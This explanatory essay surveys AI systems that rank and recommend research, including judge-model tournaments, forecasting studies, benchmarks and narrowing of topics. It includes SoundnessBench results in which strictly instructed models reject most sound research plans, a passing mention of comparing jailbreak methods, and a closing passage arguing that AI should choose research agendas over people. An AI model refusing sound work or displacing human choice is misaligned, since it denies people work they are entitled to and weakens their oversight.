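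When experiments are cheap and the goal is a measurable quantity, a system may not need another model to judge its hypotheses. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory carried them out. The test protein glows green, so the laboratory could measure success directly. People still set the goal. Most biology is harder to test. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that each test tends to be slow, costly and only partly informative, so systems have to rank many hypotheses that nobody will test.

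### Where values enter

All four systems that choose hypotheses depend on judgements about what is worth knowing. These can enter in at least five places:

| Place | Co-Scientist | Robin | AutoDiscovery | AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the goal | A scientist's request and its limits | A disease | A dataset, and what its collectors recorded | A topic or starting code |
| Default criteria | Fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability, safety | Promise as a treatment | Change in a model's beliefs | Interest, novelty, feasibility, conference standards |
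| Judge model | Gemini | A language model | The model whose beliefs are measured | The model that rates ideas, and an automated reviewer |
| Cut-off | The top 30 leukaemia drugs, for example | How many drugs a laboratory can test | How many analyses the user runs | How many ideas the system develops |
| Human pick | Oncologists chose five drugs | Scientists decide what to take further | Researchers keep the findings that make sense | Developers chose three papers |

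Software is beginning to help define the research question as well. In May 2026 Google opened Co-Scientist to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, which works with the user to define the research challenge before the tournament begins, according to Google's *Gemini for Science*. This could help a scientist who has only a vague idea, but it could also change the question. For example, it could steer a doctor who wants to help people live with fibrosis towards a search for drugs, because drugs are easier to rank.

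The judge model's values are harder to see than the default criteria, because a list of criteria doesn't show how much each one counts. Suppose hypothesis A scores 9 for novelty and 4 for testability, while B scores 5 and 7. If novelty counts for half the total, A wins by 6.5 to 6. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 6.2 to 6. Anyone using a formula would have to write down the weight, and a colleague could object to it. Co-Scientist's ranking agent has no fixed weights. It settles each comparison by a simulated debate and gives its reasons, so a user would have to read many debates to find out whether it usually favours novelty. Google DeepMind warns that agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is safe and known, while those tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong.

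A single match can determine which hypotheses make the cut-off. If two drugs are tied for thirtieth place and K is 32, the winner of a match between them gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The oncologists then see one drug and not the other, although the two had equal ratings before that match. A laboratory could reduce this problem by reading a few hypotheses from further down the list, or by choosing at random among those with similar ratings.

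Humans choose last and can't restore anything the earlier steps removed. The oncologists who chose five leukaemia drugs used their own criteria, which were about how the drugs might act on relapse and resistance. People with leukaemia might have added others, such as whether they could take the drug at home, but they would have had to state them before the tournament began to affect the shortlist.

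## Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

An AI system that ranks research ideas might be good at any of three things. It might predict which ideas will work, such as whether a drug will reverse scarring in liver cells. It might predict what a community will value, such as whether liver specialists will cite the resulting paper. Or it might judge well what ought to matter, such as whether fibrosis deserves funding more than migraine does. People call all three "research taste", but a system could be very good at one and bad at another. Most tests measure the two kinds of prediction, because experiments and publication records supply answers to check against.

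### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two methods from AI papers, such as two ways to make a chatbot break its rules, had done better on the papers' benchmarks. The leading models of the time did no better than guessing. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, GPT-4.1 picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

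Twenty-five specialists in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%), a lead of only seven pairs. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than most people would spend before committing to a project. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later used 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards to train small models for the same task.

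Newer general-purpose models can predict some experimental results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, on subjects such as dog breeds and taxi fares. Five models predicted the score after each change, and the team ran the programs to check. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and GPT-6 Astra was right 76% of the time.

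Predicting the size of the change was harder. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, where 1 would mean that they tracked the real changes perfectly and 0 that they didn't track them at all. This is more useful than it may sound. Suppose a laboratory has many ideas and runs only the one a model ranks highest. Under a simple statistical model, the laboratory can expect

gain from the model's favourite = √R² × gain from the best idea

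with both gains measured from the average idea. The square root of 0.49 is 0.7, so if the best idea would add 10 points, Opus 5.5's favourite would add about 7. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with an R² of 0.13, would find an idea worth about 3.6.

The models' reliability varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, and a laboratory starting on a new problem wouldn't know which to expect. All five models underestimated large changes. Half of the proposals were meant to worsen the score, which the team included to get a wide spread of results. A laboratory whose ideas are all meant to help would probably find them harder to tell apart. The experiment had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

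Anthropic tested a more common decision in daily research, which is what to do next. In sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude, it found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's step as better 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, 64% of the time.

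The choice of moments favours the model. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose a sensible next step 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we look only at moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will still choose sensibly in 70% of them and look far better. Anthropic said the comparison wasn't like-for-like, and in a footnote it reported a check on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those.

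These two figures allow a rough estimate. If every moment is of one kind or the other, and a share *w* of them are human mistakes, a model with these scores beats the researcher more than half the time when

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) > 0.5

which requires *w* to be more than about 0.68. In other words, the researchers would have to be going wrong in over two-thirds of their decisions. The 20% figure covers several models, so Mythos Preview's own score may have been higher, but it would have to be a lot higher to change the conclusion. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments. It shows that Claude was improving at this kind of decision, though people had still chosen what each session was about.

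Where experiments are cheap, an AI system can do well without much foresight by trying many ideas and keeping what works. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A liver laboratory can't work this way because it can't give hundreds of drugs to patients to see which guess was right.

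### Predicting what a field will value

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as skill at judging and proposing ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations:

potential impact = expected citations in year 1 + year 2 + year 3 + …

Researchers assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. It was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task. That lead of 11 pairs is too small to mean much. The trained model did better than GPT-5.4 in mathematics but worse in computer science. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs from 2025, after its training data ended, so what it learned carried over to new papers.

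This is good evidence that AI can predict citations, but there are two reasons not to call it taste. First, the papers were already finished, and an abstract usually reports what the researchers found. Recognizing that a strong result will attract citations is easier than predicting, before anyone has done the work, that an idea will lead to a strong result. Second, both papers in a pair came from the same field, so the training didn't cover choices between fields, such as whether to fund liver research or astronomy.

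Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. A paper on a popular gene has more potential citers than one on a neglected gene, so a model trained on citations will learn to rate popular genes as better subjects, whatever their medical importance. If the training used early citation counts, the model would also learn to underrate highly novel papers, because scientists are slow to recognise them.

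Another possible measure is where papers are published. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) sorted the journals of eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They reduced recent articles to short pitches that gave only the research question and the theory behind it, and trained models on earlier examples to predict the tier. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged the same pitches.

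| Judge | Correct tier (management) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Their majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |

The trained model clearly predicted journal tiers better than the editors did. But it had been trained on 4,479 management pitches labeled with their journal tiers, while the editors had only their own sense of quality. If an editor correctly thought that a paper in a top journal was dull, that judgment would count as an error. Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not as a measure of true quality.

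The models may also have learned to recognise style. When the team replaced the pitches with shorter statements that left out much of the theoretical framing, one small model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, although a larger one's fell only from 55% to 49.2%. Successful papers may be written in a recognisable way, which would help a model on this test but not when it judges a scientist's rough notes.

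The general-purpose models were also better than the table suggests. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier, so they misgraded every pitch that belonged there. When comparing two pitches directly, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 78.7% of the time, not far below the 84.3% of a specially trained GPT-4.1. These models seem to rank ideas fairly well but to be too generous when they grade them one at a time.

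*FirstPass* (2026) trains a model to predict editors' decisions, using 3,668 complete peer-review exchanges. All of these systems learn how a community receives work that researchers have already chosen and written up. Forecasting what the community will choose next is harder. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature on 52 topics up to a cutoff date, asked for up to five ideas each time, and checked them against later papers. Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, scored higher than GPT-4.1. It also made broader forecasts, though Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much this helped its score. A forecast as broad as "researchers will try to make language models more reliable" will be right every year, but it won't help anyone choose a project.

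### Ninety thousand proposals

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that whole research communities published between January and August 2026. The AI agents that wrote the proposals could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025.

The team divided each idea into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A language model then judged which parts of a human paper also appeared in a proposal. Unusual matches counted for more, according to the formula

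weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on that part)

If half the papers share a problem with another paper, a match on the problem has a weight of 1. If only one in 32 shares a research plan, a match on the plan has a weight of 5.

Researchers don't often match one another by this standard. The 2026 papers scored between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area, when the team compared them with each other. The AI proposals averaged only 18% of that human level, a score of about 2%. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level.

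The six models were mostly small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none was among the strongest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The human papers also had an advantage, because a researcher who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that January, while the agents had nothing later than 2025. Each group of agents wrote only 300 proposals, fewer than the number of human papers in any area. But most of the gap remained when the team had two of the models write up to 17 times as many.

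A low match could mean that the agents had poor taste, or that they had good ideas nobody else had thought of. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues asked eleven experienced reviewers to score 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing where they came from. Each document received two reviews. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Criterion | 2026 papers | AI proposals, average | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
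|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the cheaper models, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. The lead on soundness is narrow and means little with only 16 of its proposals in the sample, but the lead on contribution is nearly ten points. Its proposals still scored lower than the human papers on feasibility and expected success, as every model's did.

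Part of that remaining gap probably exists because the human researchers had tried their ideas and could abandon the ones that failed before writing the 2026 papers, while the agents hadn't tried theirs. The review was also less blind than the team intended. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the human papers, and this suspicion may have lowered some scores.

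The proposals that matched no human paper did worst. Their expected success was 26 points below that of human papers without a match, while the gap for matched documents was 15 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That explanation is more likely, though Boudreau and colleagues found that human evaluators also mark down the most novel grant proposals.

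Matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings from reviewers. Its proposals may have been general enough to overlap with many papers, as Qwen2.5's may have been in the test by Li and colleagues.

Zhong and colleagues think the agents struggle mainly with turning a research direction into a concrete approach, and less with finding the direction. For example, a paper by human researchers and an AI proposal both aimed to reduce the delay when a model loads parts of itself from memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded, while the AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts to load next.

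But the agents that found the right directions had help. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose freely within the field of automated research, its proposals covered 36 distinct tasks, while the same number of human papers covered 200. The proposals reached 192 only when the team assigned topics and let agents read one another's proposals. This suggests that the model could cover a field's topics when given a list but didn't come up with the list on its own.

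### Agreeing with experts

Experts can judge a proposal before anyone has done the research, which avoids the problem with finished papers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers separately scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When the team counted only judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. For the final test, the team also required one proposal to score at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would choose the preferred proposal in these pairs 77% of the time.

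Anthropic's Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, the best of 19 models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strong on other work, did about as well as chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 could be barely better than guessing or fairly close to the researchers. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

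Fable 5 also improved with more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. Opus 5.5's R² in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues also rose with more reasoning, from 0.35 to 0.49, but GPT-5.5 gained nothing from it when guessing journal tiers. Perhaps reasoning helps more with predicting whether a method will work than with predicting what editors like, though three results aren't enough to establish that. TASTE dates from August 2026 and doesn't include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

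A more modest job for AI would be to reject studies that couldn't answer their own question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 research plans extracted from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the results removed and each plan labelled sound or unsound according to the reviewers' scores. Under ordinary instructions, 12 models passed an average of 74% of the unsound plans. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they passed 19.9% of the unsound plans, but only 36.2% of the sound ones.

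Suppose a funder has 100 plans, of which 60 are sound, about the same proportion as in this test.

| Filter | Sound plans passed | Unsound plans passed | Share of passed plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Ordinary instructions | 55 | 30 | 65% |
| Strict instructions | 22 | 8 | 73% |

The ordinary filter does very little, and the strict one rejects more good plans (38) than bad ones (32). Individual models differed widely from these averages. GPT-5.4 was among the best under ordinary instructions, but under the strict ones it rejected every plan, sound or not. The conference reviewers had seen full papers with results, so their scores may partly reflect how the experiments turned out. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing results, and the models still passed 64.8% of the plans those researchers considered unsound. The models tested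 predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current ones may be better filters.

### Could a test show that AI judges better than people?

TASTE can show that a model agrees with experienced researchers, but not that it judges better than they do. Suppose experts agree on which proposal is better in each of 100 pairs, and are right about 80. A perfect judge would disagree with them on the other 20 and score 80%, while a model that copied all their choices, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

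When experts make different mistakes, a model can agree with their preferences more often than they agree with one another. It might have better judgement, or it might have learned the average opinion and apply it more consistently than any one expert does. The score would be the same either way. Tests based on citations or journal tiers have a similar limit. They can show that a model predicts a field's reaction better than people do, as Gong and colleagues probably showed, but if the whole field neglects something important, a model that rates it highly will score worse.

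Real-world results are a better test. A funder could run a prospective trial in which an AI system and a panel of experts choose from the same pool of proposals before anyone does the work. Only the projects that one chose and the other didn't can show which is the better judge. The funder would have to pay for some projects chosen only by the AI and some chosen only by the panel, hide the source of each choice from the researchers and the final assessors, and decide in advance what would count as success. It should also fund a few proposals that neither chose, to find out what both had missed.

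Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of the panel's choices succeeded and 30% of the AI's did, the funder would need about 290 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That is feasible in machine learning, where an experiment may take an afternoon. In medicine it could take a decade, and the AI system would be obsolete long before the results were available. The funder could avoid this problem by keeping the results private and having each new model choose from the original pool.

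Wen and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. Their system predicted which of two research ideas would do better, using 35 ideas, some from people and some from AI, that researchers had carried out in an earlier study. The results had never been published, so the system could not have drawn on them. It was right 63.6% of the time, though nobody had used its predictions to decide what to fund.

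A trial could show that an AI system is better at choosing projects that succeed by a given definition of success, but not that the definition is right. The AI might win by choosing popular genes if the funder counted citations, yet lose if the funder counted healthy years of life. The researchers in TASTE had this problem even within one small field. By the team's count, 23% of their disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and an experiment could settle many of those. Another 21% came from differences over how much weight to give importance, tractability and novelty, or how to combine them.

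An AI system could still be tested on how well it can predict what particular people want. For example, it could read the questions that reach the final workshop of a priority-setting partnership and predict which ten the patients, carers and clinicians there will choose. But in the children's cancer workshop, two young adults changed the top ten by describing their fatigue and pain. A model that predicted the list without their accounts would have been wrong, and its score wouldn't show whether the group was right to change its mind.

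## Do AI recommendations widen or narrow what gets studied?

If the organisers of the children's cancer workshop had begun by showing everyone an AI forecast of the final top ten, some participants might have voted for the predicted questions because they expected others to, while others might have argued harder for a question the forecast left out. Either way, the forecast would have influenced the result. Philosophers and social scientists call a prediction performative if making it can change the outcome. A forecast that a bank will run short of cash can come true because customers hear it and withdraw their money, while a forecast of many deaths in an epidemic can turn out wrong because people hear it and stay at home.

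Khosrowi argues that a system that recommends research can help science only if it is performative, meaning that it changes scientists' plans. He distinguishes five ways such a system could change what scientists study. The examples in this table are imaginary.

| Effect | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Speeds up work that people would have done anyway | A laboratory tests a fibrosis drug this year instead of in three years |
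| Expansion | Leads people to worthwhile work they would have missed | A liver specialist tests a promising compound that only soil chemists had studied |
| Misdirection | Leads people to work that isn't worth doing | Five laboratories study a fashionable gene that has little to do with scarring |
| Foreclosure | Draws people away from worthwhile work | A doctor drops a good study of patients' housing because the system only suggests drugs |
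| Prevention | Saves people from work that isn't worth doing | A team abandons a compound after the system finds an old report that it damages the liver |

Expansion and misdirection both widen the range of topics, so a wider range isn't necessarily better. Foreclosure is the hardest of the five to observe, because scientists seldom record the plans they drop.

### Why accurate forecasts prove little

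Developers usually test these systems by checking their predictions against papers published after a cutoff date, as Li and colleagues did. The scientists who wrote those papers never saw the predictions, so a good score shows that the system has learned something about the world or about how scientists choose what to study.

A high accuracy score means much less once scientists can read the predictions. Suppose a system predicts that 20 topics will grow next year, and researchers left to themselves would take up eight of them. If a funder reads the list and offers grants for all 20, researchers might take up 16. The system's accuracy would rise from 40% to 80% even though its forecasts hadn't changed, and nobody would have learned whether the topics deserved the money.

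A funder could measure this effect by publishing ten of the topics, chosen at random, and keeping the other ten secret. If researchers took up eight of the published topics and four of the secret ones, publication would seem to account for about four of the eight. That estimate would be too high if researchers had abandoned secret topics to work on published ones. Khosrowi thinks it may take sophisticated experiments to find out how these systems affect science, and complains that their developers haven't provided the evidence.

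He also objects that a topic can be likely to attract research without deserving it. Researchers may choose a topic because it is promising, but also because it is well funded or because well-connected institutions work on it. A system that predicts their choices accurately has to learn all of these influences.

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built a network of papers, scientists and substances, and used random paths through it to estimate which connections scientists were well placed to make. Using research from before the pandemic, the system picked possible treatments for COVID-19. Depending on the version, 36% or 38% of its picks were in clinical trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10% for a system that used only the content of papers. The system predicted well which drugs doctors would test, but entering a trial doesn't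 show that a drug works.

Khosrowi calls it a naturalistic fallacy to conclude that scientists should study something because they probably will. It is also a mistake to conclude that they should study something because they probably won't. For example, nobody is likely to count the pebbles on a beach, but that doesn't mean anyone should. He concludes that a recommendation needs a separate standard for what is worth pursuing.

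### A study of 41 million papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model they trained to detect AI use from titles and abstracts, they identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

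The team measured the range of topics with software that represents each paper as a point and places papers on similar subjects close together. In each field, they repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample was from the sample's centre. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. The rate was 22% lower when the earlier work used AI. The team describes the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular topic without building on one another's work.

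Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics, but their design can't show this because they compared AI papers with other papers, not science with and without AI. Papers that share any technique might cover less ground than papers that don't, so the same comparison for electron microscopy would help to show how much of the 4.63% difference is specific to AI. AI papers also can't narrow the literature as a whole unless scientists gave up more varied work to write them. Hao and colleagues found that AI users published more and were cited more even than scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

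Their most plausible explanation is the availability of data. How much scientists used AI on a topic was almost unrelated to its popularity, earlier impact or funding, but the amount of available data seemed to matter a lot. If so, AI could draw people towards questions that already have large datasets and away from those with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

Most of the AI in this study was also older than today's agents. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for analysing images. Scientists generally used these tools to carry out research they had already chosen. The team described its analysis of the period since ChatGPT as preliminary. The study is therefore better evidence about using AI to carry out research than about using it to decide what to study.

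Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared 39 million papers in medicine and social science from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, the range of topics in medicine grew at first and then contracted. Abstracts in both fields also became less likely to report that something had no effect, reversing an earlier trend. But the rush of COVID-19 research was ending at about the same time, which could also have changed what medical researchers studied.

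### Ideas that look new one at a time

Experiments on AI-generated ideas are more relevant to recommendations. They have to compare whole sets of ideas, because narrowing can't be seen in a single idea. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow the same few templates.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) began with 11,683 published papers. For each one, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and asked nine AI models for a new idea based on those papers. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas by type, and two of the researchers mostly agreed with its labels on the 150 papers they checked.

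| Type of idea | Human papers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The motive is to connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| The main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

People were more likely than the models to replace one faulty part of a method, or to separate two things that earlier researchers had confused. The team may have exaggerated the difference by telling the models to look for gaps across several papers, but the models' preference persisted when the team changed the wording. People could also draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, which the models couldn't see.

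Bao and colleagues had 26 models propose hypotheses on questions from scientists' recent preprints, and 6,749 of those scientists rated the results. Models that don't reason before answering produced similar hypotheses, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. Chen and colleagues found instead that reasoning narrowed the range of ideas. Turning it on raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7% to 71.1% in one model and from 52.2% to 59.1% in another.

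Both findings could be right, because the teams used different tasks and measures. Bao's team measured how far apart the hypotheses were in content, while Chen's counted types of idea. A model that reasons for longer might produce the same types of idea about a wider range of subjects.

All the models in Bao's study were less likely than scientists to propose that something has no effect, for example that a popular supplement doesn't slow liver scarring. Such hypotheses can save other people from wasted work. The scientists' own preferences could narrow research further. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and gave an idea's probability of being true more than twice the weight of its novelty. Scientists already crowd into familiar topics without AI, and they could still choose the most familiar ideas if an AI gave them a varied list.

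Different scientists can also receive nearly the same advice. In a pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers, based on their biographies and paper titles. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicate suggestions about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

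That overlap is modest, but it could grow quickly with the number of users. Twenty-four people form 276 pairs, while 240 form 28,680. At the same rate per pair, 240 researchers in those areas would have about 200 near-duplicate pairs. The pilot didn't measure how often the researchers' own plans overlapped, so it can't show that AI increased the overlap.

Older models had a similar problem outside science. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 on tasks such as inventing a business. The AI ideas were less varied in all four studies the paper analysed.

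### Looking where scientists don't

A system that predicts what scientists will study can also direct them to other topics. Sourati and Evans reversed their method to favour connections that the literature suggested were plausible but that few scientists were placed to make. They called the results "alien" hypotheses. A setting ran from −1, which favoured the hypotheses scientists were most likely to reach, to 1, which avoided those hypotheses regardless of merit. The best settings were usually between 0.2 and 0.3, where the hypotheses were unlikely to be published soon but still scored well on independent theoretical models, such as those that estimate a material's electrical properties. Sourati and Evans didn't test the unpublished hypotheses in a laboratory, so the results suggest the method is promising but don't show that it leads to discoveries. Evans also co-wrote the studies by Hao's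 and Bao's teams, so much of the evidence both for narrowing and for a remedy comes from the same research group.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, applied the approach to research on language models. They reduced 16,068 papers to 273 recurring concepts and scored all 3.35 million combinations of three:

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Coherence measures how plausibly the three concepts could belong in one paper. Unavailability measures how far the combination is from what any group of existing researchers has worked on. The team set β at 0.7, took the 300 highest-scoring combinations and had Claude write each one up as an idea.

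The researchers compared sets of 300 ideas by calculating the effective number of distinct ideas in each set, which is 1 if all the ideas are identical and 300 if none has anything in common with another. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas from each of four methods.

| How the 300 combinations were chosen | Effective number of distinct ideas | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
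| Claude, asked 300 separate times | 56.5 | 4.03 |
| Gemini, asked 300 separate times | 97.4 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, asked for all 300 at once | 182.7 | Not rated |
| Claude, asked for all 300 at once | 197.9 | Not rated |
| The team's method | 225.2 | 4.03 |
| At random | 250.4 | 3.75 |

Much of the similarity among Claude's answers came from how people asked. When Claude could see its earlier answers, its responses were more than three times as varied. But thousands of scientists who each consult Claude privately are in the situation shown in the first row, and none of them can see what Claude told the others.

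Random choice produced the most variety, and its ratings were only slightly lower, a gap that means little with ten ideas per method. So variety is easy to produce, but showing that the unusual ideas are good is harder. Publication records are little help, because an idea that scientists are unlikely to reach shouldn't appear in their papers soon. Artiles and colleagues say the strongest test would be to wait and see which ideas become productive. The method also can't distinguish an idea nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid because it is dangerous, so the team advises against using it in fields such as weapons-related biology without a separate safety analysis. A company that develops commercial tools of this kind funded the work.

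Scientists might also become more adventurous without any such steering. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, built an economic model in which scientists earn more when their findings improve other people's decisions. Questions lie along a line, like doses of a drug. Between two known answers a distance X apart, the uncertainty about a question at distance d from the nearer one is

d × (X − d) ÷ X

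If doctors know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, the uncertainty at 30 mg is 20 × 20 ÷ 40, or 10. If they know only the effects at 10 mg and 90 mg, the uncertainty at 50 mg, halfway between, is 20. If the gap between the known doses is small enough for AI to fill, AI removes the uncertainty.

In Gans's model, moderately capable AI can narrow research, while very capable AI can widen it. Suppose doctors know a drug's effects at 10 mg, and without AI a scientist would study 60 mg next. If AI can fill only a 5 mg gap, the scientist ignores it and still studies 60 mg. If it can fill a 30 mg gap, the scientist may study 40 mg instead, because doctors can then use AI for every dose in between. If it can fill a 70 mg gap, the scientist has a reason to go as far as 80 mg. Gans regards even the narrowing as efficient. His model assumes that AI can only fill gaps between known answers. AI's recent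 proofs of open conjectures make that assumption doubtful, and a system that could answer distant questions itself might change scientists' incentives in ways the model doesn't cover.

### Which remedies people have tested

Using models from several companies is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company give more similar answers than models from different companies. In the study by Chen and colleagues, ideas from a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. When Artiles's team asked Claude and Gemini separately, the two models shared only about 12% of their concept pairs. A second model would therefore add some new ideas, but it might share many of the first one's tendencies.

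Xu and colleagues tested a way to coordinate advice across a community. Their system scores each possible suggestion by

fit with the researcher − λ × similarity to the closest suggestion already given

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, an idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.71. An idea that fits slightly worse, at 0.77, but has a similarity of only 0.4 scores 0.73, so the researcher receives that one. In a test on the profiles of 95 AI researchers, the penalty reduced the average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit. But a language model judged the fit, and none of the researchers had to act on the advice. The method also requires someone to see everybody's suggestions, which would be difficult if scientists used competing companies' systems or wanted to keep their plans secret.

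Other remedies are still proposals. Khosrowi wants developers to state exactly what their systems predict and, before releasing them, to simulate how a community of researchers would respond. A funder could also reserve part of its budget for good proposals that no AI system had recommended, though none of these studies tested that. If the funder chose among these proposals at random, it could later compare the ones it supported with the recommended projects and get some idea of what it would have missed by funding only recommended projects.

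## If AI judged better than people, should people still choose?

No test has yet shown that an AI system is better than experienced people at deciding what is worth studying. Suppose one did, and the system could predict which projects would succeed and what people want so accurately that its research agenda would do them more good than any they would choose themselves. Some people think the system should then choose, while others think people should still choose, even though that would sometimes mean accepting a worse agenda.

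### The case for letting AI choose

Cirrhosis kills 1.4 million people a year. If an AI system's research agenda led to a treatment that prevented a tenth of those deaths, and did so two years sooner than a human agenda would, those two years would save 280,000 people. Anyone who insisted on the human agenda would owe an explanation to the families of the people who died because of the delay.

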